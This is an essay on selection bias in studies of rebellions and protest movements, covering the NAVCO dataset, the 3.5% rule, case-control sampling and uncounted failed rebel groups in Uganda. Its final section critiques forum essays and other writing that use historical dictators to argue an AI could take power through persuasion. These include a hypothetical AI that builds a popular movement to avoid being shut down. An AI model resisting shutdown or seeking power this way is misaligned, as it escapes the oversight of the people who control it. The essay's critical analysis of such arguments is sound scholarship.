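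Rebels face different problems in the countryside and in the city. Guerrillas in remote mountains are hard for the army to reach, but they are also far from the ministries and barracks they need to capture. A crowd in the main square can paralyse the government within days but is an easy target for its police. In *Location and Rebellion*, Beissinger uses this difference to question the common belief that revolutions result from weak states. Scholars have blamed several kinds of weakness, including bankruptcy, overcommitment in war, dependence on landowners and an inability to control the countryside. The last of these helps rural guerrillas, but it is less clear why it would help demonstrators near the presidential palace.

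### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan built the best-known dataset that includes failed campaigns, called NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes), for *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. A campaign needed at least 1,000 participants to be included, and it counted as a success only if it fully achieved its goal. Common Dreams' *The More Violence, the Less Revolution* (2012) reports that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

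Chenoweth and Schock (2015) counted 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns in a version of the dataset. If the other 217 were violent, the percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| | Succeeded | Did not fully succeed | All | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 56 | 50 | 106 | 53% |
| Violent | 56 | 161 | 217 | 26% |

The 112 successful campaigns divide almost equally between violent and nonviolent ones. A historian who studied only these might conclude that the choice between violence and nonviolence made no difference. The advantage of nonviolence appears only when the historian also counts the failures.

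The comparison does not show that a violent movement would have doubled its chances by giving up its weapons. People may take up arms mainly where the government is so strong or brutal that peaceful protest looks hopeless. If so, violent campaigns would fail more often whatever their tactics. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for such differences statistically. Comparing the violent and nonviolent wings of a single movement might also help, but a participant in the online discussion *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule* doubted that the two wings would start with the same prospects.

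Chenoweth and Schock used the 106 nonviolent campaigns to re-examine another lesson drawn from a famous success. Studies of the American civil rights movement had found that radical groups helped moderate ones, because officials and donors preferred to deal with the moderates. Fuller reports that contributions to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a moderate group, rose tenfold after more radical groups appeared. Some writers extended the idea to armed groups. But across the 106 campaigns, Chenoweth and Schock found that armed groups fighting at the same time did not improve a nonviolent campaign's chances of success, and were associated with lower public participation. They concluded that nonviolent campaigns with a violent flank often succeed, but seldom because of it. This does not contradict the civil rights research, since the radicals in that movement were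 mostly organising sit-ins.

Success rates also change over time. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that, since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded. Nonviolent campaigns still did better, but a prediction based on their older success rate of 53% would have been too high.

These datasets also begin only once a campaign exists. McAdam and Boudet began earlier, with 20 communities that faced energy projects. *Movement Emergence and Success* notes that a great many movements seem to arise in response to threats, but only one of the 20 threatened communities produced a movement. People with a grievance therefore have to get through at least two steps, forming a movement and then winning. Most attempts may fail at each step, and NAVCO measures only the second. It also misses campaigns that left too little evidence for anyone to list them.

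### The 3.5% rule

Chenoweth said in a 2013 talk that no campaign in the data had failed once 3.5% of the population had actively taken part. Activists in many countries adopted the figure as a target. Under the "3.5% rule", that level of participation is enough for a campaign to succeed, so testing the rule requires looking at every campaign that reached the threshold, including any that failed.

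Chenoweth published a test in 2020, in a paper of "cautionary updates" to the rule that used a newer version of the data, running from 1945 into the 2010s. Two campaigns had passed the threshold and failed. About 4% of the population took part in a revolt in Brunei in 1962, which British troops put down, and more than 6% took part in the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011. The results for the three highest levels of participation were as follows:

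| Peak participation, as a share of the population | Campaigns | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% or more | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1% to 3.5% | 41 | 25 | 61% |
| 0.25% to 1% | 94 | 43 | 46% |

Larger campaigns clearly did better, but there seems to be no threshold at 3.5%. The original rule was also less secure than it sounded, because the sample is so small. Even with a true failure rate of 15%, all 18 campaigns would succeed about one time in twenty. With two failures among the 18, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 35%.

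A historian who studied only the successful campaigns would probably have wrongly dismissed very high participation as unimportant, because 68 of the 84 in the table never reached 3.5%. Very high participation is neither necessary nor quite sufficient for success, but the campaigns that reached it had a high success rate.

It is harder to say how much the crowds caused the victories, because participation is measured at its peak and many people join only when the government already seems to be falling. Chenoweth told the Harvard Gazette that successful campaigns also need, among other things, to get security forces and business elites to stop cooperating with the government. In Bahrain, too few of them did. The security forces, many of them recruited abroad, stayed loyal, and neighbouring Gulf states sent troops to help the monarchy.

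A more recent case shows why exceptions can be hard to count. In March 2025 the Serbian monitoring group Archive of Public Gatherings estimated that 275,000 to 325,000 people, more than 4% of Serbia's population, had protested in Belgrade on a single day. President Aleksandar Vučić was still in office at the end of the year. The students who led the protests were then demanding accountability for a deadly accident at a railway station, and only later called for early elections. Whether the case is an exception to the rule depends on whether, and when, the movement began trying to remove the government.

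### Choosing cases by outcome on purpose

Gamson, Beissinger and Chenoweth spent years collecting failures. When success is rare, a researcher can learn nearly as much from a small sample of failures as from all of them. Medical researchers do this in case-control studies, where they compare people who have a disease with a group who don't and look back to see which group had more exposure to a suspected cause. The method openly selects on the dependent variable, but it includes cases with both outcomes.

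In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men who did not. Nearly all the men in both groups smoked, 647 of those with cancer and 622 of the others. The evidence came from the difference in the number of non-smokers, 2 among the men with cancer and 27 among the others. The odds of having been a smoker were about 14 times as high for the men with cancer.

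The same is true of the thousand bids for power. In the version where oratory helped, 9 of the 10 winners and 297 of the 990 losers had a gifted orator. Suppose a historian keeps all 10 winners but can study only 100 losers, chosen at random. About 30 of those losers will have had a gifted orator.

| | Succeeded | Failed, sampled | Failed, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifted orator | 9 | 30 | 297 |
| No gifted orator | 1 | 70 | 693 |

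The success rates in this sample are badly wrong. Bids with an orator appear to win 9 times out of 39, or 23% of the time, when the true figure is 2.9%. But the odds ratio, which is the odds of success with an orator divided by the odds without one, is right. In the sample it is

(9 ÷ 30) ÷ (1 ÷ 70) = 21,

and in the full population it is

(9 ÷ 297) ÷ (1 ÷ 693) = 21.

Sampling the losers shrinks both of the losers' cells by the same factor, and the factor cancels.

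A historian who knows how many losers there were can also calculate the success rates. Each sampled loser represents 9.9 actual losers, so the 30 with an orator represent 297, and the success rate with an orator is 9 ÷ (9 + 297), or 2.9%. Without that number, the historian can calculate only the odds ratio from the sample. The same sample would imply a success rate with an orator of about 0.3% if one bid in 1,000 succeeded, and about 14% if one in 20 did.

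The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng brought this correction to the study of wars and other rare events in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001). Logistic regression is a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes that can handle many causes at once. It treats the natural logarithm of the odds of success as an intercept plus an amount for each cause. Sampling by outcome leaves the amounts for the causes correct, apart from chance, and distorts only the intercept. The corrected intercept is

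b − ln[((1 − τ) ÷ τ) × (s ÷ (1 − s))],

where b is the intercept from the sample, τ is the base rate in the population and s is the share of successes in the sample.

In the example, b is the logarithm of 1 ÷ 70, or −4.25, τ is 0.01 and s is 10 ÷ 110. Subtracting ln(99 × 0.1), or 2.29, from b gives a corrected intercept of −6.54. That corresponds to odds of 1 to 693, the true odds for a bid without an orator. Adding ln 21, or 3.04, for the orator gives −3.50, which means odds of 1 to 33 and a success rate of 2.9%. King and Zeng also found that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events in small samples, and offered a separate correction.

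Studying only a sample of the failures saves a lot of work and loses little precision. King and Zeng estimated that researchers could avoid up to 99% of their non-fixed data-collection costs. For the thousand bids, ignoring 890 of the 990 losers increases the statistical uncertainty in the logarithm of the odds ratio by only about 2%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the winners, because only one of them lacked an orator. If the thousand bids were a sample from a larger history, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from just above 1 to more than 300, and studying more losers would hardly narrow that range.

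Case-control sampling depends on choosing the failed movements without regard to the suspected cause. Suppose that failed movements with a gifted speaker are twice as likely to appear in the history books as those without one, and the historian samples from the books. The odds ratio would fall from 21 to 10.5, and the historian could not correct it without knowing about the imbalance. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a bid for power before sampling any, a problem the possibility principle is meant to address.

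### Testing the rules by simulation

Many historians have time to study only two cases. Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, tested 11 rules for choosing them. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly generates random artificial data for which the true answer is known in advance.

In their artificial world the outcome depended on the cause of interest, one other factor and chance. Each one-unit increase in the cause raised the outcome by exactly one. A rule picked two cases from each artificial population, and the difference in their outcomes divided by the difference in the cause gave an estimate of the effect. They repeated this 1,000 times and calculated the typical error, for which the technical term is root mean squared error. These are some of the results for populations of 100 cases:

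| Rule for choosing two cases | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Greatest difference in the cause, with the other factor as similar as possible | 0.36 |
| Greatest difference in the cause | 0.41 |
| Greatest difference in the cause and in the outcome, with the other factor as similar as possible | 1.56 |
| Greatest difference in the cause and in the outcome | 2.05 |
| Other factor as similar as possible | 6.93 |
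| Greatest difference in the outcome | 12.79 |
| Random choice | 17.35 |

The best rules for choosing cases did not use the outcome, and adding information about it made them worse. Plümper and his co-authors advise researchers not to select on the dependent variable at all when comparing cases to test a causal claim.

The figures at the bottom of the table are less meaningful than they look. If two cases have almost the same value of the cause, dividing by that tiny difference produces a very large estimate, and a few such pairs determine the average. That is why the error from choosing by outcome varied so much, from 65 with 20 cases to 16 with 40 and 56 with 60. The ranking of the worst rules, and the claim that the best rule is up to a hundred times better, also depend on these pairs. It is more reliable to compare how often each rule gets the direction of the effect wrong. Under these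 assumptions, a random pair would get it wrong about a third of the time, and the best rule almost never would.

The simulation also tested a different problem from the usual one in studies of revolution. Its rule for selecting on the outcome picked the two cases that differed most in outcome, such as the fastest-growing country and the slowest, whereas a historian who studies two successful revolutions has two cases with the same outcome.

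The advice to ignore the outcome when choosing cases is hard to follow for revolutions. When the outcome was a simple yes or no, the better rules' errors roughly doubled, and Plümper and colleagues considered the results unreliable if there was any further complication. Because success is rare, a historian who picked two of the thousand bids at random, one with an orator and one without, would find about 97% of the time that both had failed. With only two cases and a rare outcome, it is usually better to choose a success, look for a failure that resembles it, and treat the result as a source of ideas. A researcher who can manage a hundred short studies would do better with the case-control design.

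### Tracing every case

Some researchers avoid choosing cases by studying all of them. Goertz and the political scientist Stephan Haggard call this large-N qualitative analysis. The researcher states which cases a claim covers, usually a few dozen at most, then examines the sequence of events in each to see whether the supposed cause operated. The result is the proportion of cases in which it did, such as 15 out of 20, supported by evidence from each case.

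If a researcher collects every case where an outcome occurred, the set still contains only successes. To find out how dangerous or effective something is, the researcher has to start with every case where it was present. Haggard, Goertz and Peh give the example of Graham Allison's work on rising powers in *Large-N Qualitative Analysis (LNQA)*. Allison listed 16 occasions on which a rising power had confronted a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. He also looked closely at the other four to see how war had been avoided.

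Even then, the proportion needs something to compare it with. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin examined governments that create rival armed forces to protect themselves from the army. Where there were many such forces, 21 of 29 coup attempts (72%) failed. This is informative mainly because only about half of all coup attempts since 1950 have failed. Allison's figure of 75% has no such benchmark, since his list does not include periods when no power was rising.

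Few researchers carry out the method in full. Haggard and his co-authors searched 655 books from three university presses and found about 50 that used something like it. Only a limited number of the works they collected gave every case equal attention. More often, an author studied a few cases in depth and covered the rest in a few paragraphs or pages. Haggard and his co-authors also point out that Skocpol never listed all the countries to which her theory applied, so readers can't check whether she left any out. With so few cases, one omission can matter a great deal. If a theory covers four countries and an author leaves out the one that doesn't fit, the theory will seem to fit every case when it fits only three of the four.

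## What if the failures left no record?

Tracing every case requires finding them all, and failures are much harder to find than successes. A movement that takes power can open an archive, pay historians and publish its veterans' memoirs. A group of thirty people arrested within a month may leave one file in a provincial office, or nothing. Datasets then omit more of the failures, because they usually include only movements that reached some minimum size or number of battle deaths.

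The effect on success rates can be very large. Suppose a historian finds 10 successful bids for power and 90 failed ones, and concludes that one bid in ten succeeds. If only one failure in ten left a trace, there were really 900 failures, and the success rate was

10 ÷ (10 + 900) = 1.1%.

If only one failure in a hundred left a trace, the rate was about 0.1%. The historian has the same 100 cases either way and can't tell from them which rate is right.

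### Rebel groups in Uganda

In *How Insurgency Begins* (2020), the political scientist Janet Lewis tried to identify every rebel group that had formed in Uganda since 1986, when the current president seized power. New rebel groups are small and secret, and many don't yet have a name, so Lewis held focus groups and interviewed former rebels and people who had fought them. Uganda's broad amnesty law made it easier for former rebels to talk.

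Lewis found 16 rebel groups. Four became "viable", which *Kinship and insurgency* (Merriman 2020), a report of a talk by Lewis, defines as reaching a minimal threshold of threat to the central government's authority. The best known of the four is the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), which fought the government for about two decades. The other 12 never held a base in Uganda for more than a month or two. None of the 16 took over the state, so even the successful groups completed only the first step of a bid for power.

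Most of these groups are missing from the standard data. The Correlates of War dataset includes only the LRA, so it leaves out three of the four viable groups as well as all twelve failures. UCDP/PRIO, a more detailed dataset from Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, includes seven of the 16. The main datasets cover a conflict only once the news media have reported at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year, so they leave out a group that the army destroys in its first skirmish. Of the 189 statistical studies of civil conflict that Lewis checked in ten leading journals from 2003 to 2019, 147 relied on such datasets.

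The gap extends beyond Uganda. Lewis also counted 83 armed groups active in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015. According to Gjerløw's review of her book, only 32% of them appear in UCDP/PRIO.

Leaving out the missing groups changes the explanation of rebellion as well as the count. Rebels started groups both in areas where nearly everyone belonged to one ethnic group and in mixed areas, but Lewis (2020) reports in *Civilians*, a chapter of the book, that only groups formed in the ethnically homogeneous areas became viable. A researcher who knew only about the four survivors might well conclude that ethnic loyalty or resentment makes people rebel. But Lewis's article *How Does Ethnic Rebellion Start?* concludes that ethnic mobilisation was unimportant when the groups formed and began to matter only afterwards. Ethnicity therefore seems to have affected which rebellions lasted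 long enough for outsiders to notice.

Lewis's explanation is about informers. A new group has few fighters and weapons, so a handful of villagers can destroy it by telling the government where it is. Villagers decide whether to inform partly based on rumours they hear from relatives about how strong the rebels are and how just their cause is. Kinship networks carry favourable rumours to most people in a homogeneous area, but the rumours spread less well in a mixed area, so more people inform.

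When the record begins also matters. The Correlates of War dataset dates the LRA's conflict from 1993, but the group formed in 1988. Another chapter of *How Insurgency Begins* argues that many ethnic grievances arise from the first violence, and that rebellion doesn't require them. Someone who first observes a rebellion in its fifth year could easily mistake effects of the rebellion, such as these grievances, for its causes.

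The LRA later became notorious for abducting children, but in its earliest days it tried to win villagers over, often "through song and friendly interaction", so that they would not report it. According to Lewis, it looked much like the other fifteen groups at that stage, and most of those soon collapsed. A biographer who studied only the LRA might miss this and think its friendliness explained its survival.

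With only four survivors, Lewis's evidence can't rule out other explanations. For example, homogeneous districts may also be more remote or have fewer police. She compared two pairs of groups in detail to check whether information had spread as she supposed, which helps, but two pairs is a small sample.

Lewis's count also depends on her definition of a rebel group. *The Fates of African Rebels* describes a search of newspaper articles that found almost fifty armed groups in Uganda between 1986 and 2002. If all fifty were real attempts at rebellion and only the same four became viable, the success rate would be 8% rather than 25%. Lewis also argues that most potential rebels never start where the government has good local intelligence, so the places with the fewest failed rebellions may be those where rebellion is least likely to succeed.

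### Hiding a cause or inventing one

If failures are missing at random, the odds ratio is unchanged, as in a case-control study, but they seldom are. A failed movement is more likely to have left a record if it had a gifted speaker, because the speaker attracted crowds, newspapers printed the speeches and police officers took notes.

In the version of the thousand bids for power where oratory helped, suppose that half of the failed bids with an orator left a record, but only one in twenty of the failed bids without an orator did.

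| | Succeeded | Failed | Failed and left a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifted orator | 9 | 297 | 148.5 |
| No gifted orator | 1 | 693 | 34.65 |

The true odds ratio is 21. From the surviving records, the historian would calculate

(9 ÷ 148.5) ÷ (1 ÷ 34.65) = 2.1.

A very strong cause now looks modest, and with only ten winners the historian might attribute the difference to chance. Success also looks too common for both kinds of bid. The success rate appears to be 5.7% instead of 2.9% for bids with an orator, and 2.8% instead of 0.14% for bids without one.

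In general, the odds ratio in the records equals the true one multiplied by

share of failures without the trait that left a record ÷ share of failures with the trait that left a record.

The error goes the other way for a trait that makes failures harder to find. Suppose secrecy makes no difference to a movement's chances, but half of the failed open movements left a record and only one in twenty of the failed secret ones did. The odds of success would then seem ten times as high for secret movements as for open ones.

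Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, described a related error in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn from the companies they can observe, which are mostly survivors. Denrell argued that risky practices can seem to improve performance among the survivors even if they make no difference on average. Krakovsky (2004), writing about this work for Stanford's business school, explained that risky firms tend to do either very well or very badly, while cautious firms end up in the middle, and that information about the firms that did very badly tends to disappear.

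An invented example shows how this could work for political movements. Suppose 200 movements begin with 1,000 members each. A hundred are cautious and still have 1,000 members ten years later. The other hundred gamble everything on an early uprising, after which 50 double in size and 50 collapse and are forgotten. If we count the collapsed movements as having no members, the gamblers also average 1,000, so gambling made no difference to average size. But a historian who knows only about the surviving movements will find that the gamblers are twice as large as the cautious ones.

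Gambling can look good even when it does great harm. If 80 of the hundred gamblers had collapsed and 20 had doubled, the gamblers would average only 400 members, but the survivors among them would still be twice as large as the cautious movements.

Accounting courses raised the graduates' average pay, but leaving out the low earners hid part of that rise. Gambling spreads results out without changing their average, so removing the worst results makes gambling appear to raise the average.

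Denrell thought statistical methods could correct for the shortage of data. He was more worried about how people describe what they know. According to Krakovsky, he observed that people call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. The same could easily happen when historians decide which movements had a gifted orator. If they call a winner's speeches inspired and a loser's similar speeches ranting, gifted oratory will seem to go with success even if every failure left full records.

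### The missing campaigns in NAVCO

The finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones comes from NAVCO, a dataset that includes failed campaigns. Critics doubt that it includes enough of the failed nonviolent ones. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, argues that people record a violent campaign whether it wins or loses, but a nonviolent campaign that fails early may attract no international attention.

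Chenoweth and Stephan's sources make it plausible that their list missed some failed nonviolent campaigns. They took their violent campaigns largely from systematic catalogues of wars and insurgencies. For the nonviolent ones they relied mainly on three books, none of which set out to list every campaign. One was about transitions from autocracy to democracy, so it dealt mostly with successes. Another used only English-language material available in British libraries. Chenoweth and Stephan then checked their list against other works and with about a dozen experts.

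In 2015 the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq named 13 South American campaigns that were missing from the dataset. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the dataset had omitted some cases, but replied that Lehoucq might have used different inclusion criteria.

These eleven campaigns would make little difference by themselves. Adding them to the 106 nonviolent campaigns lowers the success rate from 53% to about 50%. The rate would fall to the violent campaigns' 26% only if about 110 more failed nonviolent campaigns were missing, more than two for every failure in the data, and no violent campaigns were missing. Chenoweth and Stephan tried a similarly extreme assumption in their book, and violence still did not look more effective.

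The comparison is much less secure after adjusting for other differences between campaigns. Dworschak re-ran a statistical model from the book that adjusted for factors such as repression, population and the number of participants. Only 134 campaigns had complete data. Dworschak then added invented failed campaigns, modelled on 28 real nonviolent failures that had been dropped for missing data, and repeated this 10,000 times for each number of additions. Adding one failure usually made the advantage of nonviolence statistically insignificant.

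This is less damaging than it sounds, because the model's result had only just passed a lenient test of significance before Dworschak added anything. Adding one nonviolent failure to the 134 campaigns lowers the nonviolent success rate only from 58% to 57%, still about twice the 27% rate for violent campaigns.

Deciding whether to control for the number of participants is a more serious difficulty. Nonviolent campaigns may succeed because they attract more people, so a model that holds participation constant removes part of their advantage. But popular causes may also be more likely to choose nonviolence, so a model that ignores participation overstates the effect of nonviolence. When Dworschak left participation out, the result usually stayed significant with up to 17 added failures, or up to seven in a version that also adjusted for continent and decade. The answer therefore depends at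 least as much on how researchers treat participation as on how many failures they missed.

Because NAVCO also leaves out campaigns with fewer than 1,000 participants, the 53% is the success rate of nonviolent campaigns that grew at least that large. If only one attempt in twenty reaches that size, and all the smaller ones fail, a new group's chance of success is under 3%. *Days of Rage*, by Chenoweth, Jonathan Pinckney and Orion Lewis, acknowledges that datasets of whole campaigns favour those that have already "matured".

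Chenoweth and colleagues offered a partial solution, a version of NAVCO that records individual events. It contains more than 100,000 observations from 21 countries between 1991 and 2012, taken from Agence France-Presse news reports. A small protest that led to nothing can appear in it if the agency reported it. But they wanted to know what comes before a mass uprising, so they chose mainly countries that had had one, which meant selecting on the outcome again. They did include a few quiet countries, such as Estonia and Tanzania.

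*The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project*, by Chenoweth and Kang, describes a newer, much larger dataset of 2,734 episodes from 1955 to 2018. The dataset includes movements that wanted reform as well as those that wanted to overthrow a government. It still requires at least a thousand participants and more than a week of activity, and it relies on sources in English.

Uneven reporting can also make violence look useful. The political scientist Alexei Anisin reclassified the campaigns and found that those with some rioting or stone-throwing did better than Chenoweth and Stephan's figures suggest. Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, reply that large movements are more likely both to win and to include some violence, and that journalists are more likely to cover large movements and to report violence. Size could then explain the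 whole pattern. Anisin also extended the data back through the nineteenth century and found many violent campaigns but no nonviolent ones. Onken and colleagues point out that Hungarians used nonviolent methods to seek autonomy from the Austrian Empire, so the count of zero probably reflects gaps in the sources more than an absence of nonviolent campaigns.

### Relying on historians

Researchers who compare dozens of revolutions can't visit the archives for each one, so they depend on historians. Lustick (1996) argued in *History, Historiography, and Political Science* that this dependence introduces another kind of selection bias. Historians disagree about most important events, partly because they begin with different ideas about what matters. Political scientists tend to find the accounts that fit their own theories more convincing. If one historian blames a failed revolt on its leader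 and another blames the strength of the army, a researcher whose theory emphasizes leadership is likely to use the first account, and the revolt will appear to confirm the theory.

Researchers who study failed movements are particularly likely to have only one historian's opinion to rely on. Dozens of historians may have argued over a famous revolution, so a researcher can see where they disagree, but an obscure revolt may have been studied by only one.

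*The Problem of History Revisited*, a later essay on Lustick's argument, gives the example of feudalism. Scholars once described both ancient China and medieval Europe as feudal, but later historians rejected the term for China and questioned it even for Europe. A dataset based on the older books would contain a similarity that specialists no longer accept. The essay advises social scientists to rely on recent work by historians, check that the historians' definitions match their own, cite page numbers, and explain why they preferred one account to another. Its author admits finding this advice hard to follow. Following it would make the coding of known failures more reliable, but it can't recover a movement that no historian has written about.

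### Finding the missing failures

Local newspapers, court records and police files are better places to look for failed movements. The police take an interest in a movement before anyone knows whether it will win, so their files should contain many failures that histories leave out. But the police know most about the groups they infiltrated, and those were probably the most likely to fail. If Lewis is right, the rebels who survived in Uganda were the ones whose neighbours kept quiet. Police files may therefore exaggerate how hard it is for a movement to succeed, which is the opposite of the bias in published histories.

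Two incomplete lists can be enough to estimate how many failures are on neither. Suppose that newspapers mention 40 failed movements and police files mention 30, with 12 on both lists. The newspapers reported 12 of the 30 that the police knew about, or 40%. If they reported 40% of all failures, there were 100 in total, and 42 of them are on neither list. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a movement more likely to be on the other. In practice it often does, since newspapers report arrests, and the true total is then higher than the estimate.

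Where the sources allow it, a better method is to define the population at founding. A historian might start from a register of new political parties, or from the first issues of radical newspapers, and find out what happened to each one. Denrell and Kovács (2015), in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, did something similar for cultural practices, using the *New York Times* text archive to follow both popular and less popular ones. They found that studying only practices that had once been popular biased estimates of what drives popularity. A register of parties still leaves out groups that never registered, but inclusion doesn't depend on how a party ended.

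If the missing failures can't be found, researchers can still calculate how much they might matter. Suppose the records give an odds ratio of 2.1 for oratory, and the historian knows only that between 5% and 50% of failures with oratory left a record, and likewise for failures without it. The true ratio could be anywhere from 0.21 to 21, so oratory might have helped or harmed. If the historian can show that neither kind of failure was more than twice as likely as the other to leave a record, even without knowing how many are missing, the range narrows to between 1.05 and 4.2, and oratory probably helped, chance aside.

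Estimating the success rate requires an estimate of how many failures went unrecorded, and a thorough search of one region can provide a rough guide. UCDP/PRIO contains about a third of the 83 African groups that Lewis found. The missing groups are probably mostly ones that failed early, so the dataset probably contains an even smaller share of the failures. Nobody knows whether that share would hold for another continent or for 1910, but using it is better than assuming that the list is complete.

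## How do arguments about AI persuasion use historical successes?

Writers who think an AI could gain power through persuasion often cite people who did so. Some conclude only that such a takeover is possible, which a single success can establish. Others conclude that it is likely, which requires knowing how often attempts succeed, or that a trait such as cunning or persuasiveness causes success, which requires a comparison with people who lacked the trait or who had it and lost. Many of these writers start with the sound claim that a takeover is possible and then draw the other conclusions with little new evidence. Their arguments also leave out many failures that are easy to find, whereas historians may never find most of the small movements that failed.

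### Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, grew out of an argument between its author and a friend. The friend thought there was "mostly an efficient market for power". People notice when someone tries to seize control, and they adapt and push back. The author answered by pointing to powerful historical figures and saying, "if he could do it so can an ASI!" An ASI is an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Written out in steps, the argument is:

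1. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte each took control of a nation.
2. A superintelligent AI could do what they did, working through a human proxy or several.
3. A dictator's power would be enough for the AI's purposes, since Stalin could order his subjects to build an atomic bomb.
4. So a superintelligent AI could get the power it needed through persuasion.

History supports the first step and part of the third. The second is a claim about AI, so examples of past dictators can't establish it. If the second step is right, the argument shows that a takeover is possible, no matter how many other people tried and failed. That would refute the claim that society always pushes back successfully, but the friend had said only that it mostly does.

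The author then considers the objection that these men were lucky to live in unstable times, and replies that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could wait too. The author adds that most such figures had an unusually explicit desire for power, though he notes in a footnote that Bonaparte was more of an opportunist. Such ambition is rare in the general population but much more common among dictators, which the author takes as evidence that dictators gained power by seeking it.

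Comparing the winners with everyone else is better than just listing what the winners have in common. But people without unusual ambition hardly ever bid for power. Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 10 million adults have such ambition, that all 1,000 make a bid and nobody else does, and that 10 of them win. Ambition is then 10,000 times as common among the winners as among adults in general, yet an ambitious person's chance of winning is only 1%. Finding out whether more ambition or better speeches would have improved that chance again requires comparing the winners with the 990 losers.

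The essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail, but concludes that existing political systems probably won't withstand superintelligence. Its main reason for thinking this likely, rather than just possible, is that a smarter agent needs less luck and can back many proxies at once. The essay also says that human dictators have been able to hold power for life, but Bonaparte lost power twice and died in exile.

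### Rising from obscurity

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, another essay from the same forum, imagines an AI that can influence what people believe but can't yet safely seize weapons or infrastructure. It runs in a few large data centres, so people could shut it down if they caught it trying. The author argues that its best strategy would be to build a popular movement that would protect it, and to seek physical power later. The author calls attempts of this general kind "plausible (and even likely)", but doesn't claim that this exact scenario is the most likely one.

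The author uses historical successes to answer the objection that building a movement might be no safer for an AI than seizing infrastructure, since people might notice either one. The author replies that an AI could always find some small, low-risk way to shift beliefs, and cites the many individuals who rose from "low-level venues to leading nations".

Those individuals' successes don't show that the risk was low, because that depends on how many others tried and what happened to them. The early stages may be the most dangerous. Of the 16 rebel groups that Janet Lewis found in Uganda, 12 collapsed before they seriously threatened the government. Those groups were armed. Movements that only talked might be safer, but someone would have to count them to find out.

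The same essay cites "all of the '-isms'" of the past two or three centuries as proof that people are vulnerable to this sort of takeover. The -isms that come to mind are the ones that spread, so they prove that an ideology can take over a country, but not that a new one has a good chance of doing so.

The failure rate matters even if the author claims only that attempts are likely. An AI might try something that would probably fail, but the AI in the essay is very cautious and rejects seizing infrastructure because even a small chance of early detection is too much for it. An AI like that would start a movement only if it thought movements seldom provoked a crackdown.

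Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports a talk Hinton gave in May 2023, just after he announced that he was leaving Google. Hinton warned that AI systems that couldn't pull levers themselves could get people to pull them. He said that someone who can manipulate people "can invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself", an example in which the manipulator did not gain power.

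Hinton evidently meant 6 January 2021, when supporters of President Trump broke into the US Capitol after Trump had addressed a rally nearby. They interrupted Congress for several hours, but it confirmed Joe Biden's victory before morning, and Trump left office two weeks later. He returned in 2025 after winning an election. People still dispute how far his words caused the break-in. If his words did cause it, the case supports Hinton's claim that a speaker can get a crowd to act somewhere the speaker isn't present. But as evidence about seizing power, it counts as a failure.

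### Miller's catalogue

The economist James Miller assembled a much larger collection in his essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (January 2026). It pairs thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with cases from history, nature and business where something similar has already done serious harm. The section on power has fourteen entries, including Cortés, the Normans, the Bolsheviks, the East India Company and Bismarck. In all fourteen, the stronger or better organised party got its way, at least for a time.

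Miller's stated aim is to show that fears about superintelligence follow existing patterns, and a collection of disasters is enough to show that. But the sections open with the claim that superintelligence poses a "significant risk of catastrophe", which is about likelihood. In the conclusion, Miller adds that "again and again" the losers had let a more capable force inside their defences. Miller chose the cases because they ended badly, so the repetition shows little about how often letting such a force in leads to disaster.

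The section on hired power gives ten cases in which soldiers or contractors turned on their employers or outgrew them, and none in which they stayed loyal. The pope's Swiss guards are one loyal case it could have included. Popes have employed them since 1506, and in 1527 most of the guards then serving died protecting Clement VII during the sack of Rome. The attackers were unpaid imperial troops who had mutinied, so the sack is an example of both loyalty and disloyalty among hired soldiers.

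*Precedents for the Unprecedented* also cites invasive species, such as rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes in Guam. Ecologists have a rough "tens rule" that about one in ten species introduced to the wild establishes itself, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest. Later studies found much higher rates for mammals and birds. Ecologists could not have estimated any of these rates from the rabbits and snakes alone.

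Miller points to Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and North Korea, whose propaganda changed what millions of people valued, and cautiously infers that a superintelligence could "in principle" do the same worldwide. But those regimes already controlled the police, the schools and the press, so their propaganda after taking power is poor evidence that persuasion can win it. The entry on the Bolsheviks is more useful because it compares them with the parties they defeated. It attributes their victory in Petrograd to a combination of aggressive propaganda and control of telephone exchanges, bridges and stations that their rivals couldn't match. Since the Bolsheviks had both, the comparison can't show how much the propaganda contributed.

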